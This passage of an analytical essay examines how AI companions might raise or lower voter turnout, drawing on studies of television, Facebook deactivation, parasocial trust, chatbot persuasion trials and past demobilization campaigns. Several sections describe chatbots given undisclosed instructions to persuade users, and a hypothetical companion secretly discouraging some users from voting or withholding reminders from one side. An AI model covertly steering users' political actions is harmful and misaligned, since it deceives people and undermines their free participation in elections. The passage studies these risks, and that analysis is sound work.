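In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), the political scientist Markus Prior offered a different explanation of how entertainment affects turnout. When Americans had only a few channels, most of them showed news at the same hour. People with little interest in politics often watched anyway, because they wanted to watch television and nothing else was on, and they learned some politics by accident. Cable and the internet let them watch something else, and also let people who love politics follow it all day.

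Prior's survey evidence fits this argument. Among people with cable or internet access, those who preferred entertainment knew less about politics and voted less than those who preferred news. Among people without access, the preference mattered much less. These are correlations, and people who pay for cable differ from people who don't, but the argument explains why a large increase in available news had not made Americans better informed on average.

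Average turnout can be a poor guide to the effects of wider media choice. Suppose half of a town prefers news and half prefers entertainment. If wider choice raises turnout by 2 percentage points among those who prefer news and lowers it by 3 among those who prefer entertainment, the town's turnout falls by only half a point, but the gap between the two groups grows by 5 points.

A companion gives people more control over what they hear than cable did. Someone flicking through channels sees a few seconds of news, and someone scrolling through social media sees a cousin's post about the election, but a companion mostly talks about whatever its user brings up. A user who never mentions politics could talk to it for an hour and a half every day of a campaign without learning that an election is coming, while another user could spend the same time discussing the candidates. If Prior's argument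 is right, companions would make the first user less likely to vote and the second more likely.

### Taking the screen away

If screen time crowds out politics, people who give some of it up should participate more. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, tested this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election, while the comparison group stayed off for only one week.

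Leaving either platform had no detectable effect on turnout. Overall political participation fell, mainly because people participated less online. People who left Facebook did not score clearly better or worse on political knowledge overall, though they seemed to know less about general news and may have believed less misinformation.

Social media is a poor proxy for pure entertainment because it also carries politics. People who left lost a distraction, but they also lost headlines, arguments and reminders to vote, and the effects of these losses may have cancelled out. They also may not have spent the freed time on anything political. In an earlier experiment before the 2018 midterms, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and that people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone.

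Six weeks is also very short compared with the time television took to spread. At the rate Gentzkow estimated for presidential elections, six weeks of television would lower turnout by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which no experiment could detect. The 2020 result is good evidence that a few weeks of absorbing screen use before a big election doesn't keep many people from voting. It provides little evidence about the effect of ten years of such use, or about midterm or council elections.

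### How much people talk to chatbots about politics

Companions would be less likely to draw attention away from politics if people discussed politics with them. The best figures on this are for Claude, a general chatbot made by Anthropic. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026), and published further figures after the vote in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

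| US conversations on Claude.ai | One week before mid-October 2026 | Election Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Touching on politics more broadly | 5.75% | about 10% |

A month before the election, about one conversation in 200 was about elections or voting, and on election day about one in 20 was. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of other Claude data for the newsletter Free Systems, also found that people talked about politics more around elections. In April and May 2026, politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. In eight states that held primaries in May, its share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. The share of conversations about tax fell by twice as many percentage points as that rise after the April filing deadline.

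Many people can have political conversations even if these make up a small share of all conversations. If someone has 200 conversations in a month and asks in one of them where to vote, only half a percent of her conversations are about the election, but that one may be all she needs.

The 5.75% figure for Claude is also close to Facebook's. According to the same Free Systems analysis, Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw in their feeds. But Facebook showed those posts to people who hadn't asked for them, whereas Claude's users usually have to bring up politics themselves. Prior's uninterested viewer might therefore see political posts on Facebook but encounter no politics on Claude.

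People also use Claude largely for work and study, so these figures may not describe companion use. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a bad day may be less inclined to bring up ballot measures than someone using it to write a report. But most companionship with AI happens on general chatbots, where the same person can both seek company and write reports.

### Learning about politics from a chatbot

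Many voters use chatbots to look for political information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote.

The institute, a government research body, then tested what people learn this way. In randomized trials, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. People became better informed about the subjects they had researched, and the chatbot helped almost exactly as much as the search engine. This held even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

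These trials are convincing evidence that chatbots can inform people who ask. They don't show whether companions draw attention away from politics, because the researchers gave everyone a subject to look up, and a woman who talks to her companion about her novel has no such assignment. The trials also measured knowledge rather than voting, and the sessions were short.

Chatbots may be most useful in the kinds of races where television did the most damage. Gentzkow found that television hurt knowledge and turnout most in House races, which it barely covered. In 2026, Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, than in other races. Chatbots don't have the space limits that keep most newspapers and television stations from covering those contests.

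The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who felt overwhelmed by the 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Others who had researched their choices with AI told the paper they voted with more confidence. These people had voted or meant to, so their stories don't show whether a chatbot gets anyone to vote who would otherwise have stayed home, though someone facing 61 names could plausibly give up without help.

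Very few people seem to let AI decide how they vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reported on voters who did, but requests about whom or what to vote for appeared in about one in 10,000 conversations in Anthropic's October sample.

Chatbots can also make voting easier. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now supplies registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials. Claude shows a banner pointing to the same organization's voter guide when users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026). Both should help people who know there is an election but are unsure how to vote, though users who never ask about voting won't see the banner.

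### What companion time replaces

Television gives a rough idea of how much AI companions could reduce turnout by taking up people's attention. Character.AI users spend an average of 93 minutes a day on it, about a third of the four and a half hours that an American television household watched in 1950. If the effect on turnout were proportional to time, ten years of such use would lower a person's chance of voting by about 0.7 percentage points in midterm elections and 0.2 in presidential ones.

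That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It could be too low because Gentzkow measured the effect on whole counties, including people who had no television. But in the 1950s television took people away from newspapers and radio news, while someone who starts talking to a companion today may mostly be giving up videos, games and social media. Replacing an hour of comedy clips with an hour of conversation wouldn't reduce how much she knows about the election.

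A companion would do more harm if it replaced a habit that exposes the user to political news by accident, such as having the radio on while cooking or reading the local paper over breakfast. Losing fifteen minutes of either could matter more than losing an hour of video. The harm would also be greater in a council election than in a presidential one, because a presidential campaign is hard to miss, while a council election may get only a leaflet and a few paragraphs in a paper the user no longer reads.

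The companion could partly make up for this by reminding the woman writing her novel that the council election is on Thursday. She would still know less about the candidates than a neighbour who reads the paper, but she could ask the companion about them.

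## How trust in a familiar voice moves people to act

A leaflet could also tell the woman writing her novel that the council election is on Thursday. If she is more likely to vote when her companion tells her, the relationship must have added something to the message. A friend's text seems to work much better than the same words from an organization, but she may want to keep her friend's good opinion. It is less obvious why anyone would act on what an AI says. The closest parallel that researchers have long studied is people's attachment to presenters and performers who have never met them.

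### Intimacy at a distance

Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, traces the study of people's bonds with media figures to a 1956 article by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl. They wrote that radio, television and films let people meet a distant star as if he belonged to their own circle. They called this "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" a para-social relationship (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). Researchers now use the term for any felt attachment to a figure that doesn't return it as a person would.

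Horton and Wohl called the intimacy an illusion, though viewers do feel it. Someone who has watched the same presenter every afternoon for ten years knows her taste, her jokes and her troubles with her weight. When she recommends a book, it can feel like a tip from a friend, even though she doesn't know the viewer exists.

Unlike a presenter, an AI companion can "talk back", as Hwang and colleagues put it, so a user who doubts its advice can raise the doubt with it instead of settling it alone. Many companions also remember earlier conversations and adapt to how the user likes to talk. Psychologists have long argued that people grow closer by confiding in each other, and Hwang and colleagues note that users tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, partly because a chatbot is always available and never seems annoyed.

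These differences suggest that a companion could be more influential than a presenter, but a presenter also has advantages. Her viewers know that millions of others trust her, and they have seen whether her recommendations turn out well. A companion has only its record with one user, who also knows that a company sells it. Evidence about broadcasters is therefore a useful guide to what trust can do, but a companion may have less influence than a broadcaster.

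### Oprah Winfrey endorses Barack Obama

Oprah Winfrey had presented a national talk show since 1986 and had never endorsed a candidate until she backed Barack Obama in May 2007, eight months before the Democratic primaries began. Her recommendations had already increased book sales. The shops that Nielsen tracked sold about 12,000 copies of *Anna Karenina* in the three months before she chose it for her book club and 643,000 in the three months after.

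Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes*, used sales of Oprah Winfrey's magazine to work out where her fans lived. They used 2005 figures, from before anyone could have subscribed because of Obama, and compared counties within the same state, adjusting for race, age, income, education and many other factors. In states that held primary elections, 10% higher circulation was associated with a vote share for Obama 0.34 percentage points higher and adult turnout 0.06 points higher. Garthwaite and Moore estimated that Winfrey's endorsement brought Obama about a million extra votes in total, though Moore told CBS News that he placed less weight on the exact number.

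The turnout figure is a share of all adults, few of whom vote in primaries, so even a small rise can matter to a candidate's share of the vote. In a county with 100,000 adults and the average turnout of 18%, 18,000 people vote. If half of them choose Obama, and a 0.06-point rise in turnout brings out 60 more people who all choose him too, his share rises by 0.17 points, which is half of the 0.34. So as much as half of Winfrey's help may have come from getting people to vote, rather than from changing whom they voted for.

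We can also roughly estimate the effect on each fan. If the relationship holds down to a circulation of zero, which is a big assumption, Winfrey's whole following raised turnout by about 0.6 points. About 16 million people, or roughly 7% of American adults, read each issue of her magazine. If only those readers responded, their turnout rose by more than 8 points. But circulation only indicates where fans live, and if a quarter of all adults were fans, fans' turnout rose by about 2.5 points.

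Winfrey's fans were not randomly distributed across counties, so Garthwaite and Moore checked whether her readers already favoured candidates like Obama. Her magazine's circulation did not predict his vote in the 2004 Illinois primary for the US Senate, how liberal the local US House member was, or how well Democrats did in earlier Senate elections. These checks mostly concern whom people voted for. The main safeguards for the turnout result are an adjustment for turnout in the 2004 primary and the lack of a link between turnout and the circulation of two magazines with similar readers, *Self* and *People*. The evidence that Winfrey got people to vote is therefore decent, but weaker than the evidence that she won votes for Obama.

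In states that held caucuses, where taking part usually means attending a meeting at a fixed time, higher circulation was associated with a higher vote share for Obama but not with measurably higher turnout. Garthwaite and Moore suggest that the endorsement wasn't enough to overcome the greater burden of attending. That fits the calculus of voting, in which a trusted voice may add to D, the benefit of voting, without lifting it above C, the burden of voting, when C is large. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between caucuses and primaries could be due to chance.

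Fame alone doesn't seem to be enough. KQED cites a 2010 North Carolina State University report that found endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates. Film stars play other people, while Winfrey had spent two decades talking to her viewers as herself. The theory of parasocial relationships would predict that this made the difference, but three celebrities are too few to prove it.

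The type of election also mattered. Garthwaite told Northwestern University that voters in the 2008 primary were choosing between two people more than between two sets of policies. Such a choice leaves more room for a personal recommendation to influence voters, and a council election in which they have never heard of the candidates may leave even more.

### Creators who seldom mention politics

Winfrey almost never talked about candidates, which may have made her more persuasive when she finally did. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested this idea with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged random groups to follow five creators whom they didn't already follow:

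- progressive creators who mostly covered politics
- progressive-minded creators who mostly made videos about other things, with an occasional one about an issue such as climate change or public health
- creators who almost never touched on politics

A control group got no recommendations, and another group got similar progressive messages by text and email, with no creator involved. To keep some participants watching, the researchers paid them $20 for each fortnightly quiz they passed. The quizzes covered the creators' non-political content, so nobody earned money for learning the politics. The main results are based on these participants, who watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator.

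Following progressive creators moved people's policy views to the left by about 0.1 SD compared with following non-political ones, and the effect was about the same whether the progressive creators mentioned politics seldom or constantly. Those who seldom mentioned it had made far fewer political videos, so each one probably had a much larger effect. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy.

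This is the best evidence that a bond built on other subjects can make political messages more effective. It isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of creator differed in more than trust. The mostly political ones were also more openly partisan, which puts some people off. Chmel and colleagues found the largest effects among people who felt most connected to their creators, but they couldn't assign that feeling at random. The texts and emails generally had smaller effects than the videos, which again suggests that the messenger mattered, but the quizzes also made people pay closer attention to the videos.

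Chmel and colleagues found no evidence that the creators changed voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity, and they checked turnout against official records. American turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, so there were fewer people left to mobilize. The researchers had also split their sample into many groups, so they could easily have missed a rise of a point or two. But the same people's opinions and donations to political causes did shift measurably. Trust evidently helped change people's opinions but had little effect on whether they voted.

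Companions resemble creators who seldom mention politics, since most conversations with them are about something else. Users have also given them more time and trust than a viewer gives a creator over 15 videos. Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because people who follow creators without being paid probably form stronger bonds than paid participants do.

### Seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot

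A chatbot can keep talking with one person until she has decided, and this seems to be much better than a creator's video at getting her to act, at least if the action is easy. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both.

Each participant said how much they supported a real petition, for example to stop the use of facial recognition or to protect trees, then chatted with one of several leading AI models for about seven minutes. For most participants, the researchers had instructed the model to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. The rest had a neutral conversation about something like recycling or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, everyone could sign by going to a separate web page, entering a name and email address, agreeing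 to receive emails from the organization behind the petition and clicking a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. People in the first experiment also donated 8p more of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor when they could have switched it to another charity.

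The conversations also changed opinions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions in the first experiment, combining five models with three kinds of instruction, and eight in the second, each using a different strategy. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

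With so few versions of the conversation to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The figures also describe these versions, not individuals, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. A direct test of one technique, giving people facts about the issue, makes the result more convincing.

In the first experiment, models told to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for models given other persuasive instructions. But signing rose by about the same amount in both groups, about 12 points with the fact-supplying models and 13 with the others. Versions that people said they learned more from also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but reported learning had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15). Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment, where supplying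 facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

Every strategy, including presenting facts, raised signing by at least 16.2 points, but facts worked no better than other approaches. Helping people plan exactly when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

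This matters for demobilization because an AI can apparently change whether people act without teaching them anything new. The other conversations surely contained some facts, since it is hard to discuss child poverty without any. But a plan to sign after supper or a reminder of what someone already cares about isn't a factual claim, so nobody could prove it false.

The two effects also appeared in different groups. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it but hadn't acted. Before an election, many citizens likewise have a preferred candidate but no firm plan to vote.

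### Why the effect can't simply change sign

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to get people to act and never tried to stop anyone from signing, so their results don't show that a chatbot could keep 19.7% of its users from voting.

A small change in how much voting is worth to people can lower turnout as easily as raise it. Suppose that five people in a hundred would start voting if it were worth slightly more to them, and another five would stop if it were worth less by the same amount. If turnout is harder to move in one direction, it must be because it is harder to change the value people place on voting in that direction.

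There are good reasons to think that discouraging people from voting is harder than encouraging them to sign a petition. The petition was on the next screen, so the conversation only had to affect what people did within a minute or two. Discouragement from a companion would have to last until the polls closed, despite everyone else's reminders to vote. Habitual voters already act on their belief that they should vote, so an AI would have to get them to stop. And the most useful single technique was making a plan, which has no obvious equivalent for keeping people from voting.

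On the other hand, staying at home takes no effort. Someone already reluctant to go needs only agreement that missing this one wouldn't matter much. Without an experiment, it is hard to know how much this offsets the difficulties.

The effect on voting would probably be smaller in either direction, because voting takes more effort than signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues also offered people a tedious way to help that was closer to voting in the effort it took. Each click on the screen raised 3p for the organization, up to 100 clicks. The persuasive conversations increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

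The participants were also paid to talk to an AI they didn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion is getting people into the conversation. This is less of an obstacle for an AI companion, because its users come back every day by choice. But they also choose the subject, and someone who wants to talk about her sister may not want to spend seven minutes on electoral reform.

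### Familiarity and memory

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI earns trust by remembering people. For five days, 992 participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile of each participant drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about them.

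With each conversation, people felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and more useful, and this was equally true of all three versions. Closeness averaged a little above 4 on the scale and rose by about 0.15 points per conversation, and the versions ended up within a tenth of a point of each other. Spending time with the AI seems to have built the bond, whether or not it remembered anything.

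After the first conversation, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalized versions than from the version that had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when an AI acts as if it knows them before they have got to know it. But the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the wording of its instructions may have caused their reluctance. The gap had narrowed by the fifth day.

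Memory did have subtler effects. People revealed more about themselves to the version with memory, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a test at the end, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned either analysis, so both results need to be replicated.

Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a stress-management chatbot that used a memory and data from a wearable device. Its users found it more personal than a separate group found a version without these features, but they did not feel significantly better understood. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion, average helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, as people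 learned how it tended to respond. However, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people trusted AI health advice more when it was personalized.

The first five days of a relationship may not be typical of what follows, and closeness that rises for a week could later level off or fade. In the month-long British trial of warmer and colder AIs, people grew more attached but felt less and less understood.

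More troublingly, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after five days of talking to the versions with a memory or with no information. This didn't happen with the version that had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that such a large file of facts made the AI seem more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend.

Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so something else may have caused the change, such as spending a week dwelling on difficult relationships. If the AI did cause it, a companion could gain influence in two ways. Its user would give more weight to what it tells her, and she would ask fewer people who might tell her something different. If she stops asking a friend about her boss, the friend also has fewer chances to mention the election.

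### Which way trust pushes

The results for creators who rarely mentioned politics suggest that trust could make a message much more effective at changing opinions. The evidence from the one long experiment with a chatbot is less clear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot quietly argued about a policy. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

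Estimates of the effect on turnout range from none detectable for the creators to perhaps 2.5 percentage points among Winfrey's fans, or more if she had few fans. Her endorsement was rare and famous, and it came in a contest where most people don't vote. A couple of points is therefore a generous estimate of how much a trusted companion could raise someone's chance of voting in a minor election by openly encouraging them to vote. The effect in a presidential election would probably be much smaller.

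Trust in a chatbot can strengthen only the messages it gives. The large general chatbots mostly give practical help to users who ask about elections, so trust should make these users slightly more likely to vote. In *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain*, Hoffmann argues that chatbots can raise turnout by giving people quick, free and personal information about parties and procedures. He draws on a representative survey of 1,200 people in Germany from January 2026. But people who ask a chatbot about politics are probably more interested in politics to begin with, which could explain any link in the survey between asking and voting.

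Trust could also discourage voting without any political message, because a companion comments on many things that compete with an election. Suppose the novelist tells hers at seven on Thursday evening that she is exhausted and that it is raining. It might reply that she has had a hard week and deserves a quiet night. This would be a pleasantry from an unfamiliar chatbot, but it may feel like permission to stay in when it comes from one she has confided in for a year. The companion could instead sympathize and mention that the polling station is open until ten, and her trust would then make going more likely. No published trial appears to have compared how these two replies affect turnout.

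## Deliberate attempts to keep people from voting without lying to them

An AI companion can keep someone from voting by accident, for example by telling a tired novelist on the day of a council election that she deserves a quiet night. A campaign, state or company that controlled the companion's instructions could do this deliberately, perhaps with much greater effect. Earlier attempts to keep people at home provide some evidence of how much greater.

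Campaigns can gain by keeping an opponent's supporters at home. If two candidates have 1,000 supporters each and one supporter changes sides, the winner leads by two votes. If she stays at home instead, the lead is one. Keeping her at home is worth half as much as winning her over, but it takes a smaller change in her attitude, because she only has to lose interest in her own candidate and doesn't have to like another.

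A candidate would need to lower turnout more among the opponent's supporters than among their own, though a foreign government that wants a rival country's elections to seem lacking in legitimacy might settle for a general fall in turnout.

### Attack advertising

An attack advertisement might discourage people from voting even if everything in it is true, unlike attempts that rely on lies, such as giving a false election date. Political scientists have argued for 30 years about whether attack advertisements keep people from voting.

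In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) showed people campaign advertisements that differed only in tone. Seeing a negative advertisement lowered intentions to vote by 5%. It also weakened people's sense of political efficacy, the belief that taking part makes a difference. In the 1992 Senate elections, turnout was lower in races with negative campaigns than in those with positive ones.

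Wattenberg and Brians (1999), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, doubted that the finding that attack advertising demobilizes voters held outside the laboratory, and reported that national survey data directly contradicted it. Ansolabehere and his co-authors replied the same year that aggregate data confirmed their result. *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, counts this reply as a successful replication. The reply is weaker support than a new experiment by other researchers would be, because it came from the original team and reanalysed existing data.

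In 2007, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner's *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* updated an earlier review that had found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning works as its practitioners intend or does the damage its critics fear. The research literature had more than doubled since that review, but the main conclusions still held. Taken together, the studies did find that negative campaigns lower people's sense of efficacy, their trust in government and their satisfaction with it, according to Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*.

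Attack advertising seems to make people feel worse about politics without keeping many of them from voting. Similarly, reappraisal after the 2016 election calmed people without reducing the political action they planned.

An average effect of about zero could still hide opposite effects on different people. *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes Lau and colleagues, who found some sign that negative campaigns raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents. But this finding came from only nine studies and wasn't statistically significant. Someone who wants to change an election result would need a larger and more predictable difference.

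### The "Deterrence" audience

In 2020, Channel 4 News obtained data on almost 200 million American voters that Donald Trump's campaign had used in 2016. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted voters into eight audiences so the campaign could show each one different advertisements on Facebook and elsewhere. One audience was called "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist later publicly described it as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote", as The National Memo recounts.

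The audience included 3.5 million Black Americans, and Channel 4 News found that the campaign had disproportionately put Black voters in it. This is good evidence of intent because the campaign wrote down which citizens it wanted to stay home, which campaigns don't usually do.

The evidence that the effort worked is much weaker. HuffPost UK's *Trump's 2016 Campaign 'Targeted 3.5m Black People To Deter Them From Voting'* repeats a claim that it could have been crucial to Trump's victory. Black turnout fell in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and that alone could have lowered it. A list of names also doesn't show how many of those people saw an advertisement, or what they would have done without it.

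Scholars disagree about Cambridge Analytica, the firm most closely associated with that campaign, which said it could tailor messages to people's personalities. The mathematician David Sumpter doubts that its personality profiling helped Trump win. Laterza replies that critics should look at everything the firm did, not only the profiling. Settling the matter would require comparing people who got the advertisements with similar people who didn't, and nobody appears to have done this for 2016.

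### "Do So" in Trinidad and Tobago

Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, worked on a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago that told people not to vote. Graffiti, billboards and music videos urged young people to cross their arms and refuse to take part in politics, under the slogan "Do So". The gesture came from Percy Villafana, a pensioner who had crossed his arms to keep the prime minister off his property. According to Global Voices, most citizens thought his defiance had caught on by itself.

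Delić and Bassant report in *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad* that Jack Warner, a football official and opposition politician, paid for the Trinidad campaign. They rely on a former SCL employee's written statement to the FBI and on emails in which Warner's lawyer arranged payments of $62,000 and $15,000. The lawyer also sent SCL a list of marginal constituencies one month before the general election.

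The two men who ran the project disagree about its purpose. In a recorded sales talk, Alexander Nix said that young Afro-Trinidadians would stay home, while young Indo-Trinidadians would vote because their parents told them to. The client's party was more popular among Indo-Trinidadians. Sven Hughes, who designed the campaign, denies that it targeted anyone by race. SCL's polling report for the party supports Nix's account, as it describes the campaign as focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters. The party denies any relationship with Cambridge Analytica, though one of its coalition partners later admitted to "discussions and some engagement" with SCL.

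A call to abstain from voting as an act of resistance is neither true nor false, so no fact-checker could have objected to it. The deception was about its source. Young people thought they were joining their friends in a protest, but they were following a slogan that a politician had paid for, and the protest helped his side.

The opposition won. Cambridge Analytica's political arm boasted on its website that it had influenced the result, and the claim spread widely, helped by a 2019 Netflix documentary. Delić and Bassant say more carefully that the campaign "may have swayed" the election.

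Turnout figures do not support the claim. According to IFES's *Republic of Trinidad and Tobago*, turnout rose from 66.0% of registered voters in 2007 to 69.9% in 2010, the highest in the seven parliamentary elections between 2000 and 2020. The number of votes rose by almost 73,000.

As with Italian television, turnout could have fallen in one group even though total turnout rose. If young Afro-Trinidadians made up a tenth of registered voters and "Do So" cut their turnout by 5 percentage points, the loss would not be noticeable in a national rise of almost four points. Turnout figures by age and ethnic group could show whether this happened, but none appear to exist.

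Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the two main opposition parties ran as allies in 2010. In 2007 they won about 53% of the vote between them, but they ran separately and took only 15 of the 41 seats. The alliance could account for most of the change of government even if every young person had ignored the billboards.

Nix and his colleagues also had a strong commercial reason to take credit for a victory. "Do So" was a demonstration meant to win SCL a contract worth $4 million or $5 million, which it never got because Nix quarrelled with the party leader during his slide show. The attempt is well documented, but there is hardly any evidence that it worked.

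### Reminding only one side

A company could also tilt an election by helping only some people to vote. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warned in 2014 that Facebook could do this with the voting reminders it had tested on election day. If it showed them only to users who were likely to support one candidate, that candidate would gain votes without Facebook telling anyone anything false. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering, but he did not accuse Facebook of having done it.

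His worry is better supported than "Do So", because experiments have measured the effect of such reminders. In 2012 Facebook's reminders directly raised turnout by about 0.24 percentage points. If a company reminded a million supporters of one party but not a million supporters of the other, the first party would gain about 2,400 votes, not counting any effect through friends. That is enough to change the result of a small number of elections.

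Reminding only one side's supporters to vote is not clearly demobilization. Supporters of the other side who never expected a reminder do what they would have done anyway, so the company has only mobilized one side. But if a companion has reminded all of its users for several elections and some have come to rely on it, switching the reminder off for the half who support one side would lower turnout among people who would otherwise have voted. The effect on the election result would be the same in both cases.

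It is also very hard for people to notice that they didn't get a reminder. A voter who saw a "Do So" billboard could wonder who had paid for it, and Facebook's users might have compared screens. A companion's conversations are private, and users have little reason to suspect that it talks differently to other people.

### Eight months of advertising to two million voters

The best evidence on how far a well-funded campaign can widen the turnout gap between the two sides comes from the 2020 presidential election. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a random group of voters, which gave researchers a control group.

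In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) analysed the public voting records of 1,711,547 people whom Acronym tried to reach with online advertisements and 287,735 whom it left out. Acronym had chosen voters without strong loyalties who might or might not vote. Those it found online received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months.

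Acronym often promoted real news articles, and did almost nothing else after August. Most of its material was therefore not traditional attacks. It wanted people who leaned towards Trump to change their minds, not stay at home, so any fall in their turnout was a side effect.

Average turnout didn't change. It was 54.6% in both groups, and the estimated effect was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.2. But the two sides moved in opposite directions:

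| Voters | Effect on turnout | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaned towards Biden | +0.4 points | 0.2 |
| Leaned towards Trump | −0.3 points | 0.3 |

Taken alone, the fall among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups is statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.036). Partway through the study, the researchers decided to divide people by their modelled support for Trump, because party registration was missing for most of the sample. They had seen data on early voting by then but not the final turnout. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the results and found larger effects with a different statistical method. It attributes the larger effects to the method and doesn't dispute the original findings.

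Aggarwal and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Some people who leaned towards Trump may have come to think worse of him but still not liked Biden enough to vote for him, so they abstained. Others may have kept their opinion of Trump but lost some enthusiasm. The researchers couldn't distinguish between the two because they didn't know whom anyone voted for. A hostile companion might try to produce either effect, which in this study would have come from material that was largely ordinary news.

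The effect was small for the money. Acronym spent about $2.70 per person it targeted. At that rate, advertising to 100,000 people on each side would cost about $540,000, and would bring out 400 more Biden leaners and keep 300 Trump leaners at home. Even if all of them would have voted the way they leaned, the margin would change by 700 votes, at roughly $770 each. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore find it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 decided that election. At Acronym's rate, that amount would have changed the margin by about 200 votes.

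Cost offers less protection against a companion, because a company that already runs one can change its instructions for almost nothing and would not need many votes to make the effort worthwhile. The small effect Acronym achieved is more reassuring. It reached undecided and irregular voters hundreds of times each and moved their turnout by a fraction of a percentage point, although it might have done more in an election with fewer competing messages. Its data also excluded anyone over 55, because the organization had lost part of its records.

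### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

People choose to talk to a chatbot, unlike advertisements, which interrupt them. A company that runs a chatbot could give it undisclosed instructions to argue for a position whenever it fits naturally into the conversation, which is known as stealth persuasion. Velez and colleagues have run the only long field experiment on this. They tried to change an opinion rather than keep people from voting, but they faced the same practical problem as a hostile operator would.

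They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and the other features people expect from ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. They spent four weeks getting used to the service, and their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

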